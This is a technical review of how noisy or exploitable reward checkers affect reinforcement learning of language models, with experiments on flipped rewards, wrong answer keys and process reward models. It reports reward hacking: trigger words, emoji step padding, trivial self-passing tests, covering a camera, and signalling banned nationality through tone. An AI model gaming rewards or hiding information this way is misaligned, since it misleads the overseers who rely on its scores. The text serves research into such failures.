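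$$\dot p = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,\big[p(1-p)\big]^2$$

where $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. One factor of $p(1-p)$ is the gradient from the two-action example (0.21 at $p = 0.3$), and the other converts a change in the parameter into a change in probability. Everything in the formula except *J* is positive, so the sign of *J* decides the direction. Above zero, errors die out however noisy the oracle is. Below zero, they take over. Hence the paper's title, *Rate or Fate?*, since noise with a positive *J* changes only the rate. The formula also shows that a model can't learn to solve a problem it never solves, because at $p = 1$ nothing moves.

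With a KL penalty, the policy instead settles where the pull of the reward balances the pull of the reference model. If *J* is negative, the policy ends up worse than the reference model but doesn't fail completely. If *J* is positive, the settling point depends on how large *J* is, so random noise also lowers the final accuracy. Gupta and Joshi use this to interpret a study by El Mansouri and colleagues, in which random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points. That study used a KL penalty, though it also had a fixed budget and no clipping.

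Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems. They ran each program against its tests, flipped the result with chosen probabilities and trained for 1,410 updates without a KL penalty. The figures are averages over five runs per setting, on 594 other problems:

| *J* | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved | Change from base model |
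|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The sign of *J* predicts the correct direction of change in every row, which is good evidence for that part of the prediction. The evidence for the predicted speed is weaker. An oracle with *J* = −0.1 should harm the model at roughly a tenth of the speed at which a perfect oracle improves it, yet it wiped out nearly all of the model's ability in the time the perfect oracle added 8 points. Rad and colleagues suspect that the failing model wrote longer and longer answers. Answers over the length limit got no reward even if their reasoning was on track, and those extra false negatives would have lowered *J* further.

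The "fate" half of the claim remains untested. After 1,410 updates the noisy runs were still behind the clean one, and Rad and colleagues say they can't tell where the curves would end.

In the two rows with *J* = 0.3, the oracle with only false positives did worse. Rad and colleagues take this as support for their result about the end of training, but that result favours the oracle with only false positives, because the remaining error shrinks as $1/t^2$ if the oracle has no false negatives and as $1/t$ if it has some.

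The paper's main equation does predict the observed order, in which false positives slow learning more than false negatives, but for a different reason. At 13% accuracy, close to where training began, an oracle with only false negatives gives few rewards, so their standard deviation is small, and dividing by it magnifies each one. If all the problems were equally hard, the model would learn about 2.3 times as fast from this oracle as from one with only false positives. With eight attempts per problem, as in the experiment, the advantage falls to about 1.25 times, because most groups contain no reward. The order reverses once the model gets more than half of its attempts right. For random errors, the common advice to fear false positives more than false negatives may therefore hold only while the model is weak. Errors that the model can learn to trigger are a separate danger.

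### Flipped questions

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, report that models can tolerate a surprising amount of reward noise. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems using PPO with no KL penalty. For a random share of the questions, they flipped the rewards for every attempt, so that wrong answers earned 1 and right answers 0. With 40% of questions flipped, the model's score on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% without noise. Training failed with 50% of questions flipped, where *J* is zero.

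This looks like the inverted oracle from the four-decision example, with *J* = −1 on 40% of the questions. The model didn't learn to get those questions wrong, probably because nothing about a question indicated that its rewards were flipped. The updates from flipped and unflipped questions acted on the same parameters and mostly cancelled, leaving a net signal of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 in the right direction. The model also had little chance to memorise the flipped questions. If each update used 128 different questions, the 150 updates in the reported curves covered about 19,000 of the 57,000 questions, and few came up twice.

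Tic-Tac-Toe has only a few thousand legal positions, so the common ones recur often during training. When a search evaluates a position incorrectly, the error results from the arrangement of the pieces, which the model receives as input.

Reaching 72% with noisy verdicts also doesn't show that the verdicts taught the model much mathematics. In another run, Lv and colleagues ignored correctness and rewarded the model for phrases such as "first I need to", and it still reached 70.21% before its answers became so long that the length limit cut them off. Both noisy figures are also the best scores during training, so they hide any later decline.

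Models vary a lot in how much error they tolerate. According to Gupta and Joshi, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same study with 30% of questions flipped, although *J* is 0.4 there and the theory predicts only slower learning. Lv and colleagues attribute Llama's poor tolerance to its weaker reasoning, which the formula for *J* doesn't include. The formula also describes only the average update, and Lv and colleagues sampled only four attempts per question, so a run could have drifted far from the average.

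Experiments by Plesner and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi summarise, suggest that flipping individual answers hurts the final result. Flipping only 10% of individual answers lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while flipping up to 15% of whole groups kept the best result within 2 points of the clean run. Lv and colleagues, by contrast, chose to flip whole questions because they expected flips of individual answers to slow learning without hurting the final result much.

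GRPO's normalisation is a likely reason. Suppose all eight attempts at a question are correct. If the oracle flips all eight rewards, they remain equal, so every advantage is zero and the rewards produce no gradient. If it flips only one, that correct answer gets an advantage of −2.65, which pushes the model strongly away from it.

Lv and colleagues also replaced artificial flips with trained reward models on open-ended questions. In pairwise comparisons, a policy trained with a 75% accurate reward model lost to one trained with an 85% accurate model by a net 4 points. With a 65% accurate model, the gap was about 25 points. Accuracy may not be the only cause, because the weakest reward model's scores also clustered near the middle of the scale, which made good and bad answers harder to tell apart.

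### Wrong answer keys

A checker with a wrong entry in its answer key makes the same mistake every time that question comes up. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, argue that random flips are a poor model of such errors. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, using its own wrong answers to mathematics problems as the answer key.

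Earlier researchers trained on supposedly wrong answers from a version of this dataset and found almost no harm. Zhu and Kang discovered that many of these answers were right. Some problems had several valid answers but the original key listed only one, and in other cases the checker failed to match equivalent answers written in different formats. They removed 16.4% of the data and kept 12,769 problems whose labels were wrong.

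Training on these labels led to scores 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than training on correct ones, 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC, another set of competition problems. The gap grew steadily with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%. With several attempts at each problem, the model also scored up to 6.1 points below the base model. Its average reward during training was much higher than with correct labels, as one would expect, since the wrong labels were answers it already tended to give. Zhu and Kang call this a loop of confirmation bias.

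Gupta and Joshi reconcile the two papers, whose titles and abstracts sound opposed, by pointing out that they study different kinds of noise. At moderate noise, though, the losses are about the same. Lv and colleagues lost 3.8 points on MATH-500 with 40% of questions flipped, and Zhu and Kang lost a little over 3 with half the labels wrong. The results diverge at 50%, where flipping stops all learning but wrong labels don't. A wrong label is milder because it rewards only one particular wrong answer, while a flip rewards all of them. With half the labels wrong, *J* averaged over questions is still well above zero.

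The run with only wrong labels is harder to reconcile with the theory. Only wrong answers ever earned a reward in that run, so *J* is negative, and accuracy should fall towards zero under the model of Rad and colleagues. Yet the trained model did better than the base model on a single attempt, and about as well as a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box.

The likely explanation is again that a network shares its parameters across questions. Each wrong answer is specific to one problem, but they all share the boxed format, so the format carries over to new problems. The mean-field analysis only sorts answers into right and wrong, so it leaves out everything else that the rewarded answers have in common.

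Random labels, which carry almost no information, did far more damage than consistently wrong ones. Zhu and Kang replaced the labels with random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, and accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the base model, even though they stopped that run early. With these labels, almost no answer earns a reward. When one of 16 attempts happens to match, GRPO gives it an advantage of +3.87, and the model takes a large step towards a lucky guess. This is an inference from the formula, but it would explain the greater damage.

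Real annotation errors also harm training. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and found errors in 372 of them. Five models scored 5 to 12 points lower when trained on the uncorrected examples than when trained on the corrected ones.

### When random rewards seem to help

A model should learn nothing from random verdicts, which have *J* = 0. But Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Shao and colleagues in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, about three quarters of the 29.1-point gain from correct rewards. If rewards with no information can help this much, the oracle's errors may hardly matter.

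The gains were narrow. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with the same treatment, and most of the gain disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer set of problems. Gupta and Joshi list three competing explanations.

Shao and colleagues point to clipping, one of the factors the bias bound leaves out. Clipping limits the ratio of a word's new probability to its old one, so a likely word has more room to rise than an unlikely one. At a 20% limit, a probability of 0.5 can reach 0.6, while 0.01 can only reach 0.012. Random updates that should cancel may then add up to favour whatever the model already prefers. For this model, that was code-style reasoning, which happens to work well on MATH-500.

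Another group suspects that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the test problems. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reproduce the rest for 54.60% of them, compared with 3.80% for Llama-3.1-8B. Training may have made it better at recalling memorised answers. On a benchmark the model had not seen, the group found stable gains only with correct rewards.

A third group calculates that the clipping effect is too small to matter, which agrees with Rad and colleagues' finding that clipping has no first-order effect when updates are small. The group also reports gains on models outside the Qwen family and attributes them to the strength of the model. Recall of the test can't easily explain gains in models that hadn't memorised it.

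The studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings, so the dispute is still open. But none of the explanations requires a random verdict to contain information about the answer. In other models, random rewards had the effect that *J* = 0 predicts. They added 0.6 points in the Python experiment, and they stopped Qwen2.5-7B from learning when Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on half the questions. The objection gives more reason to distrust MATH-500 scores from one model than to doubt the gradient analysis.

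In the Tic-Tac-Toe experiment, the weak-oracle model's scores fell on benchmarks including MATH-500 and AIME 2024. If training with uninformative rewards can raise a score on such a benchmark by 21 points in one model and lower it in another, some of that fall could come from the training itself rather than from what the model learned from the search. Gupta and Joshi recommend a control run with random rewards, which here would show how much 100 updates change the scores when the verdicts carry no information.

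## How can a model collect step rewards without solving the task?

An exploitable error, one that the policy can learn to trigger, becomes more common during training even though the checker stays the same. Suppose a checker accepts any answer that contains a certain word, and 5% of the policy's answers contain it. Those answers always earn a reward, while the others earn one only when they are right. The update therefore makes the word more common, so the next batch contains more false positives, which reinforce the word again.

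### Rewarding the word "python"

Egashira and colleagues measured this effect by planting errors in an otherwise perfect checker. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using a variant of GRPO for 500 updates. Qwen's accuracy on new sums depended far more on the kind of error than on its rate:

| Planted error | Qwen's accuracy after training |
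|---|---|
| None | 85.6% |
| Rejects half of the right answers at random | 84.1% |
| Accepts half of the wrong answers at random | 82.2% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% |

Before training, the model scored 20.6% at the sampling temperature used in training and 53.3% with less random sampling. Training with the "Certainly" error therefore improved the model, but much less than clean training did. Training with the "python" error destroyed its ability to do the task.

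The difference comes from what the model tends to write along with each word. With "Certainly", it opened its answer with the word and then mostly did the sum correctly. With "python", it wrote Python-like code that it couldn't run, then gave an arbitrary number as the code's output.

Egashira and colleagues describe this link with a number they call conditional advantage. They take all the answers that contain a trigger and average the advantages that a perfect checker would have given them. A positive value means that answers with the trigger tend to be better than the rest. They then trained OLMo about 60 more times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Four of those runs show the pattern:

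| Rewarded phrase | Answers containing it at the start | Conditional advantage | True accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases that accompany good answers led to a plateau. Once every answer contains the phrase, all attempts at a question earn the same reward, so the advantages are zero and learning stops. The other two phrases have almost the same negative conditional advantage, but the more common one ruined the model and the rarer one did no visible harm. The model probably became accurate before the rarer phrase could spread. Correct answers also earn the full reward, so by then using the phrase earned no more than doing the sum.

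A checker's error rate at the start of training does little to predict whether training will fail. If "reason step by" was about as common in wrong answers as in answers overall, that checker began with a *J* of about 0.87, and the model ended at 2%. A checker that accepted half of all wrong answers at random had a *J* of only 0.5, yet OLMo reached 87.4% with it. A checker that accepted approximate answers on only one side of the true value began with fewer false positives than one that accepted them on both sides, but the model trained with it was less accurate.

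Systematic false negatives were much less harmful, because the model could learn to avoid them. In an extreme test where the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen switched to Chinese and kept improving.

A false positive also has to occur reliably for the model to exploit it. When "python" triggered the error only half the time, the model didn't exploit it and training was close to normal. At 80%, Qwen's accuracy began to collapse but started to recover after about 100 updates. A simpler explanation for the 50% result than Gupta and Joshi's is that a "python" answer, which is almost never right, gets an average reward of 0.5, while a correct answer always gets 1. They attribute the result to a conditional advantage that was too low, but conditional advantage depends on the true rewards, so it doesn't change with how often the error occurs.

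The model must also find the trigger. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so the same faulty checker did not harm it. Testing a checker on one model's answers therefore can't show that it is safe for another model.

Egashira and colleagues also tried switching between the faulty checker and a perfect one. For the errors that caused a plateau, using the perfect checker on every tenth update restored most of the lost accuracy. With "python", this slowed the collapse only slightly, and preventing it required the perfect checker on every second update. In most cases the trigger survived because the model learned to combine it with correct work. The faulty checker then accepted everything, so the model learned only from the updates with the perfect checker.

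Policies also find triggers that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi describe a run judged by a language model in which 94.26% of the policy's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:". In another experiment on mathematics, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted.

### When every step pays

Egashira and colleagues judged only whole answers, so their results concern outcome rewards. When each step earns a reward, the same kinds of trigger can appear at every step, and the policy may also be able to control how many rewards it collects.

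Say a PRM scores the steps of a mathematics solution from 0 to 1, and the score before any work is 0.5. The table compares three ways of turning invented step scores into a reward for the whole attempt:

| Attempt | Step scores | Sum | Minimum | Change from start to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the problem | 0.8, 0.7, 0.9 | 2.4 | 0.7 | +0.4 |
| Solves it, then writes "Step done" four times | 0.8, 0.7, 0.9, then 0.2 four times | 3.2 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
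| Plans a solution but never carries it out | 0.8 five times | 4.0 | 0.8 | +0.3 |
| Makes a mistake in the last step | 0.8, 0.7, 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| Writes "Thank you" and stops | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | +0.3 |

Summing the step rewards favours the plan that doesn't solve the task, and it also rewards the four empty steps in the padded solution. Adding a reward of 1 for a right answer doesn't fix this, because the padded solution then totals 4.2 and the plan 4.0, while the plain solution totals 3.4.

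Taking the minimum removes the reward for padding, because an extra step can't raise the minimum. But a short attempt with one overrated step then scores higher than an honest solution that contains a harder step. Using the change in score ranks the honest solution first here, but only because the PRM scored its last step higher than the "Thank you". If the PRM had scored the "Thank you" at 0.95, that attempt would have ranked first.

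A policy can collect step rewards by padding its answer even if the oracle makes no errors. Restating the question is a correct step, so a perfect judge of correctness would approve it every time, and summing the step rewards would encourage the policy to keep doing it. The oracles in the Tsinghua games are less exposed to this because a Sudoku with ten empty cells allows only ten correct fills. In written reasoning, however, the policy decides where each step ends and how many steps to write.

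### Emoji at 0.20 each

This happened in an early experiment with step rewards for language models. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO on mathematics problems. Every run included a reward for a correct final answer, and some added scores from a trained reward model. The table shows accuracy on the MATH benchmark, with the model always choosing its most likely next word:

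| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 24.90% |
| Correct answer only | 30.58% |
| Correct answer and a model's score for the whole answer | 30.57% |
| Correct answer and summed step scores | 11.16% |
| The same, with the Clip remedy | 30.30% |
| The same, with the Delta remedy | 30.68% |
| The same, with both remedies | 31.44% |

The figure for summed step scores comes from the first of five passes through the training data, because performance got worse after that. So one pass was enough to leave the model performing far below its starting level, despite a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.1.

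The policy had learned to write more and more steps, until some contained only a word or an emoji. In one example, such steps scored between 0.12 and 0.20, and the whole attempt received a total reward of 146.42. The PRM was right to score these steps low, but the scores were still positive. A correct answer was worth 5, which is less than the total for 34 such steps at 0.15 each.

The PRM's training data may have contributed. To label a step, Gao and colleagues had a model continue from it eight times and marked the step correct if any continuation reached the right answer. A needless step easily passes this test because the model can still reach the right answer after it.

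The obvious remedies didn't reliably work. Gao and colleagues built padded solutions by hand, and some still outscored the original with a penalty for each step or with the score divided by the number of steps. Normalising the scores only delayed the damage, and accuracy fell from 29.66% after two passes to 12.36% after five.

The Clip remedy subtracts a threshold from each step's score and sets any positive result to zero. With a threshold of 0.7, a step that scores 0.8 receives a reward of 0 and an empty step that scores 0.2 receives -0.5, so adding steps can never increase the total step reward.

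The Delta remedy gives a step its own score minus the score of the next step. When training adds up the rewards from a given step onwards, the later scores cancel:

$$(s_k - s_{k+1}) + (s_{k+1} - s_{k+2}) + \dots + s_{K-1} = s_k$$

Here $s_k$ is the score of step $k$ and $K$ is the number of steps. The last step gets only the reward for the final answer. Every earlier step gets its own score plus that reward, however many steps follow. Under this formula, a model that writes another step instead of stopping still earns that step's score, so it has a small incentive to pad. Clipping removes that incentive, which may be why the two remedies worked best together.

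Stopping the damage didn't make the step scores very useful. With both remedies, the model gained 0.86 points over training on correct answers alone. Across the three 7B models, the difference on MATH ranged from −0.42 to +0.40 points. These are old models, and the PRM was small, so we can't infer much from these results about what a better PRM could add.

### Judging an attempt by its worst step

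In Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, the policy learned to plan without solving. They give an example of a nine-step attempt in which the first three steps plan the solution and the other six carry it out, with mistakes. Their PRM gave good steps positive scores and bad ones negative scores. Under the usual rule, the credit for a step is its own score plus all the scores that follow:

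| Step | PRM score | Credit under the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | 2.54 |
| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | 1.57 |
| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| 4 (solving) | 0.90 | −0.17 |
| 5 (solving) | −0.53 | −1.07 |
| 6 (solving) | 0.70 | −0.54 |
| 7 (solving) | −0.70 | −1.24 |
| 8 (solving) | −0.22 | −0.54 |
| 9 (solving) | −0.32 | −0.32 |

The PRM correctly penalised the bad steps and gave the fourth step, which was fine, a score of 0.90. But summing the step rewards strongly reinforces the planning and discourages all six solving steps, including the good ones. The policy can improve its reward by planning and then stopping.

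Cheng and colleagues' method, which they call PURE, replaces the sum with the lowest score in the attempt. Every step up to and including the worst one gets that lowest score as its credit, and the steps after it get zero. The reasoning is that early steps may have led to the worst one, while later steps can't change it. In practice they use a softened version that multiplies each score by a weight:

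$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

The lowest score gets the largest weight, and as the setting $T$ approaches zero, it gets all the weight. In the nine-step example, this weighting gives every step a small negative credit, with the largest penalty on the first mistake. The range of possible credits no longer grows with the number of steps.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 39.5 on five mathematics benchmarks before training with either rule. With the sum rule, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the average was about 30. This happened even in a run that also used verified answers for a tenth of the problems. With the minimum rule, step scores alone raised the average to 49.3, compared with 48.3 for verified answers alone. Adding verified answers for a tenth of the problems to the step scores raised it to 53.3.

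The 53.3 is misleadingly high, because nearly all of the lead comes from AMC23, a set of 40 competition questions on which that model scored 82.5% and the other two scored 60%. On the remaining four benchmarks, the three models' averages lie between 45.3 and 46.0. The combination also did best on two other base models, by smaller margins, so it probably helps somewhat.

The comparison of the sum with the minimum is much more convincing, because the gap is large and both rules used the same PRM. But these scores also come from the best checkpoint of each run, and the run with step scores alone later fell from 49.3. From training step 270, its step rewards kept rising while its answers got worse. The policy had learned to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The PRM reads from left to right, so its score for an opening step can't reflect the fact that no solution follows.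 Cheng and colleagues saw the PRM exploited in every run that relied on it alone. The minimum rule had delayed the exploitation but hadn't removed the false positive that made it possible.

Changing the baseline to the average step score of the other attempts put solutions with many steps at a disadvantage. The policy then learned another way to collect reward, by putting the entire solution into one very long step, which left no separate steps to score.

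### Rewards that cancel around a loop

Rewards for intermediate progress caused problems long before language models. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm described a program that was learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. It earned extra rewards for progress along the way and learned to ride in a loop, collecting them repeatedly.

A year later, Ng, Harada and Russell proposed a form of extra reward that makes such loops worthless. As Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains, it starts with a potential $\Phi$, a number for each state that estimates how promising it is. Moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ earns

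$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

on top of the task's own reward. With $\gamma = 1$, moving from a position with potential 0.4 to one with 0.6 earns 0.2, and moving back costs 0.2, so a loop earns nothing. Over a whole attempt of $T$ steps, all the intermediate terms cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential of every final state is zero, the total extra reward is $-\Phi(s_0)$. The starting state doesn't depend on the policy, so every attempt from that state gets the same extra amount and the best strategy stays the best. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) stresses that this holds even if the potential is wrong, but that attempts of finite length must end with a potential of zero. In the invented example, the final score wasn't set to zero, so an attempt with an overrated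 last step could still win.

The guarantee covers which strategy is best, but not how long the policy takes to find it. Wiewiora studied learners that keep a running estimate of the future reward for each action in each state. He proved that adding potential-based rewards leads to the same updates as adding the potential to the learner's initial estimates, so a bad potential has the same effect as bad initial estimates. If the initial estimates are too low, the time a learner needs to reach the goal even once can grow exponentially with the problem's size. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026), which takes its potential from a language model, warns that a bad one "can slow learning arbitrarily".

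For policy-gradient methods such as GRPO, the guarantee has a different drawback. If training credits a step with all later rewards, the potential-based rewards add $-\Phi(s_t)$ to the credit of whatever action the policy takes in state $s_t$. That amount doesn't depend on the action, so it doesn't change the average gradient. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (2023) proves this and adds that the extra rewards can make individual updates noisier. A good potential can make them less noisy, but on average it doesn't help the policy learn which step was better.

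Training can get that information only by crediting each step with just its own change in potential, as some progress rewards do. But then the potential terms no longer cancel, and a wrong potential can train the model to make the wrong move. Any step reward that changes the average update therefore gives up some of the protection against a wrong potential.

The rewards from the Tsinghua game oracles don't have this guarantee, because they are judgments of moves rather than differences in potential, and they replace the game result instead of adding to it. If Yuan and colleagues had kept the game result as the reward and used the search's evaluation of each position as a potential, even the 100-simulation search couldn't have changed which strategy was best. The average update would also have been the same as with the game result alone.

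### Credit for one step at a time

The game policies are protected because each move gets credit only for its own reward. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose this rule as a safety measure for AI systems whose plans people can't fully follow. They call it *MONA*, short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Each update covers only one step, so any foresight has to come from an overseer who judges whether the step will be useful later. In Tic-Tac-Toe, the tree search has this role.

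In one experiment comparing ordinary reinforcement learning with MONA, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program that had to pass them. The tests earned a reward if they were valid, whether or not they covered the whole problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning also credited the tests with the program's later reward, and the model learned to write valid but trivial tests that its programs passed easily. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. MONA used the same rewards but gave the tests no credit for the program's reward. The measured reward was lower, but the programs did better on the good tests. Each method had ten runs.

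Farquhar and colleagues also prove that, under this rule, a policy has no incentive to influence later states or rewards. Suppose a Minesweeper oracle approves every move once half the board is open. If training summed the rewards, the policy could learn to reach that stage quickly and then play carelessly for as long as possible. When each move gets credit only for its own reward, the update never reinforces an early move for leading to that stage. But once the game gets there, the policy can't learn to play carefully, because every move gets the same reward.

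The policy still copies the oracle's mistakes too, such as playing the losing corner in Tic-Tac-Toe. Ordinary credit assignment with a reward for the game result could have corrected them.

One-step credit doesn't prevent loops either. Suppose a Sokoban oracle wrongly approves stepping right from one square and left from the next. The policy learns both moves without any planning and walks back and forth until the game ends. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't stop exploits that need only one step. In the programming task, for example, the model could write a program that recognises each test and prints the expected answer.

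They also tested imperfect approval in a small grid world where the learner should push one block into a hole. It can cheat by using a block to cover a camera, which lets it collect a reward for each block it pushes in. With noisy approval, the one-step learner did the task less consistently. Letting it look further ahead helped, and even with a lot of noise there was a setting at which it did the task without cheating. But the noise was artificial, so this is a poor test of an overseer that makes the same mistake every time.

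A more serious problem appeared when approval was based on results. In a loan task, the model had to summarise an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan using only the summary. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision. They scored each summary by giving it to a fixed copy of the model and checking whether the copy made the right decision. Although each summary was credited only with its own score, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of its writing.

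Monte Carlo step rewards judge a step by continuing from it, so they can bring back exploits that one-step credit would prevent. The risk is greatest when the final check has loopholes. In Sudoku or Tic-Tac-Toe, the rules determine the result, so a continuation can be unrepresentative but can't reach a false win.

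## How reliable are the process oracles in use, and do they beat outcome-only rewards?

Exact solvers are the most reliable process oracles, and they have clearly beaten outcome-only rewards. Sampled continuations, trained PRMs, language-model judges and experts have a mixed record, and researchers have rarely compared them with outcome-only rewards using equal compute.

### Exact solvers

The Sudoku oracle compares each digit with the puzzle's only solution, so it can't misjudge a step. It also uses almost no compute. Yuan and colleagues measured 0.065 milliseconds of processor time per move for Sudoku, 0.46 for Minesweeper and 98 for Sokoban, where the oracle has to search for a plan. Even the Sokoban oracle adds only about a second to each training update.

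Even an exact solver can give feedback that doesn't quite match the goal of the task. When no move is certain, the Minesweeper oracle approves the cell least likely to hold a mine, which isn't always the move most likely to win the game. Suppose one cell has a 20% risk and would reveal nothing useful, while another has a 21% risk but would settle the next three moves. The riskier cell may well be the better choice, but the oracle rejects it. The oracle also rewards correct flags, although a player wins by opening every safe cell, with or without flags.

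### Why sampled continuations mislabel steps

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a task that asks for the sum of the smallest and largest prime factors of 10101. A solution correctly finds that 10101 = 3 × 7 × 481, but then treats 481 as prime and answers 3 + 481 = 484. Since 481 = 13 × 37, the right answer is 3 + 37 = 40.

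Gao and colleagues labelled a step good if any continuation sampled from it reached the correct answer. The step that calls 481 prime can therefore get a good label, because a continuation may correct the mistake by factoring 481 as 13 × 37 and go on to reach 40. Conversely, a correct step gets a bad label if the rest of the problem is so hard that every sampled continuation fails.

If each continuation has probability $q$ of reaching the right answer, then $K$ continuations mark the step as good with probability

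$$1-(1-q)^K$$

Whether the step is correct affects this only through $q$. Two invented steps show what follows:

| Step | Chance of success per continuation | Marked good with 8 continuations | Marked good with 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, but the model sometimes recovers | 20% | 83% | nearly 100% |
| Right, but the rest is hard | 5% | 34% | 96% |

With more continuations, the good step is marked correct, but so is almost every mistake from which the model can recover. Scoring a step by its share of successful continuations doesn't solve the problem either, because the wrong step would get 0.20 and the right one 0.05.

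Xie and colleagues compared such labels with human judgments of the same steps. With seven models producing the continuations, the labels agreed with the humans 61% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Larger models didn't help. A general model with 32 billion parameters reached 63%, while a mathematics model with 1.5 billion reached 67%. One likely reason is that a stronger model recovers from more mistakes. When the researchers used a language model to find continuations that corrected the step in question, and counted those as failures, agreement rose to between 67% and 71%.

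A PRM trained on the uncorrected labels learns the same errors. It gave the false claim about 481 a score of 88.9 out of 100, compared with 35.8 from a PRM trained with the researchers' corrections. In another example, it gave 40.3 to a correct conversion of a number from base 3, which the PRM trained with corrections scored at 89.1.

Some of this disagreement is harmless, though. If the aim is to get final answers right, a mistake from which the policy always recovers does no harm, although Xie and colleagues argue that a step's correctness shouldn't depend on who finishes the solution. If the current policy produces unlimited continuations from before and after the step, the change in its success rate is exactly the step's advantage under the outcome reward. Training on that change gives the same average update as outcome-only training, with less noise.

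Real continuations fall short of this because their labels reflect the success rate of the model that finished the attempts, so they become outdated as the policy changes. The labels are also noisy because they come from few samples. Suppose a model completes a Sudoku from some position 5% of the time, and a good move raises this to 6%. With 100 continuations before the move and 100 after it, the standard error of the difference is 3.2 percentage points, about three times the real gain, so good moves will often get negative rewards. Reducing the error to one percentage point would take about 1,000 continuations per position.

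The continuation baseline in the first version of Yuan and colleagues' paper had another weakness. The policy reasoned before each move, but the 100 continuations ran without reasoning to save compute, so they measured the chances of a different and probably weaker player.

### What ProcessBench shows about PRMs and judges

ProcessBench is a collection of mathematics solutions in which people have marked the first mistake, if any. A judge has to find that mistake in each flawed solution and approve every step of each correct one. It receives a success rate for each group and an overall F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of the two rates. A judge that approves everything scores 100% on correct solutions, 0% on flawed ones and 0 overall.

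The table shows Xie and colleagues' results for Omni-MATH, a set of very hard problems, along with the average F1 over all four of the benchmark's problem sets. The last column is a rough estimate of *J*, which the benchmark doesn't include. The estimate is based on the assumptions that correct solutions have ten steps, that flawed ones have four good steps before the first mistake, and that the judge's errors are independent.

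| Judge | First mistake found | Correct solutions approved | Average F1 | Rough *J* on Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 55.2% | 83.0% | 73.5 | 0.6 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 45.2% | 65.6% | 61.9 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as judge | 36.6% | 90.9% | 61.2 | 0.4 |
| Xie and colleagues' corrected PRM | 32.9% | 61.9% | 57.4 | 0.4 |
| Skywork-PRM-Qwen2.5-7B | 14.0% | 41.9% | 42.1 | 0.1 |
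| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 14.2% | 73.0% | 31.5 | 0.1 |
| EurusPRM-Stage2 | 23.1% | 19.1% | 31.3 | 0.3 |

Under these assumptions, the best PRM here approves about 98% of good steps but also about 40% of first mistakes. Math-Shepherd, whose training labels came from sampled continuations, approves 97% of good steps and 84% of first mistakes. The typical error on hard problems is therefore a false positive. EurusPRM-Stage2 is much stricter. Its F1 is almost the same as Math-Shepherd's, but its *J* may be more than twice as high, so F1 alone is a poor guide to how useful a judge would be in training.

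The two language-model judges in the table date from 2024, so current models would probably do better. Small general models do very badly. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average F1 of 5.1 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

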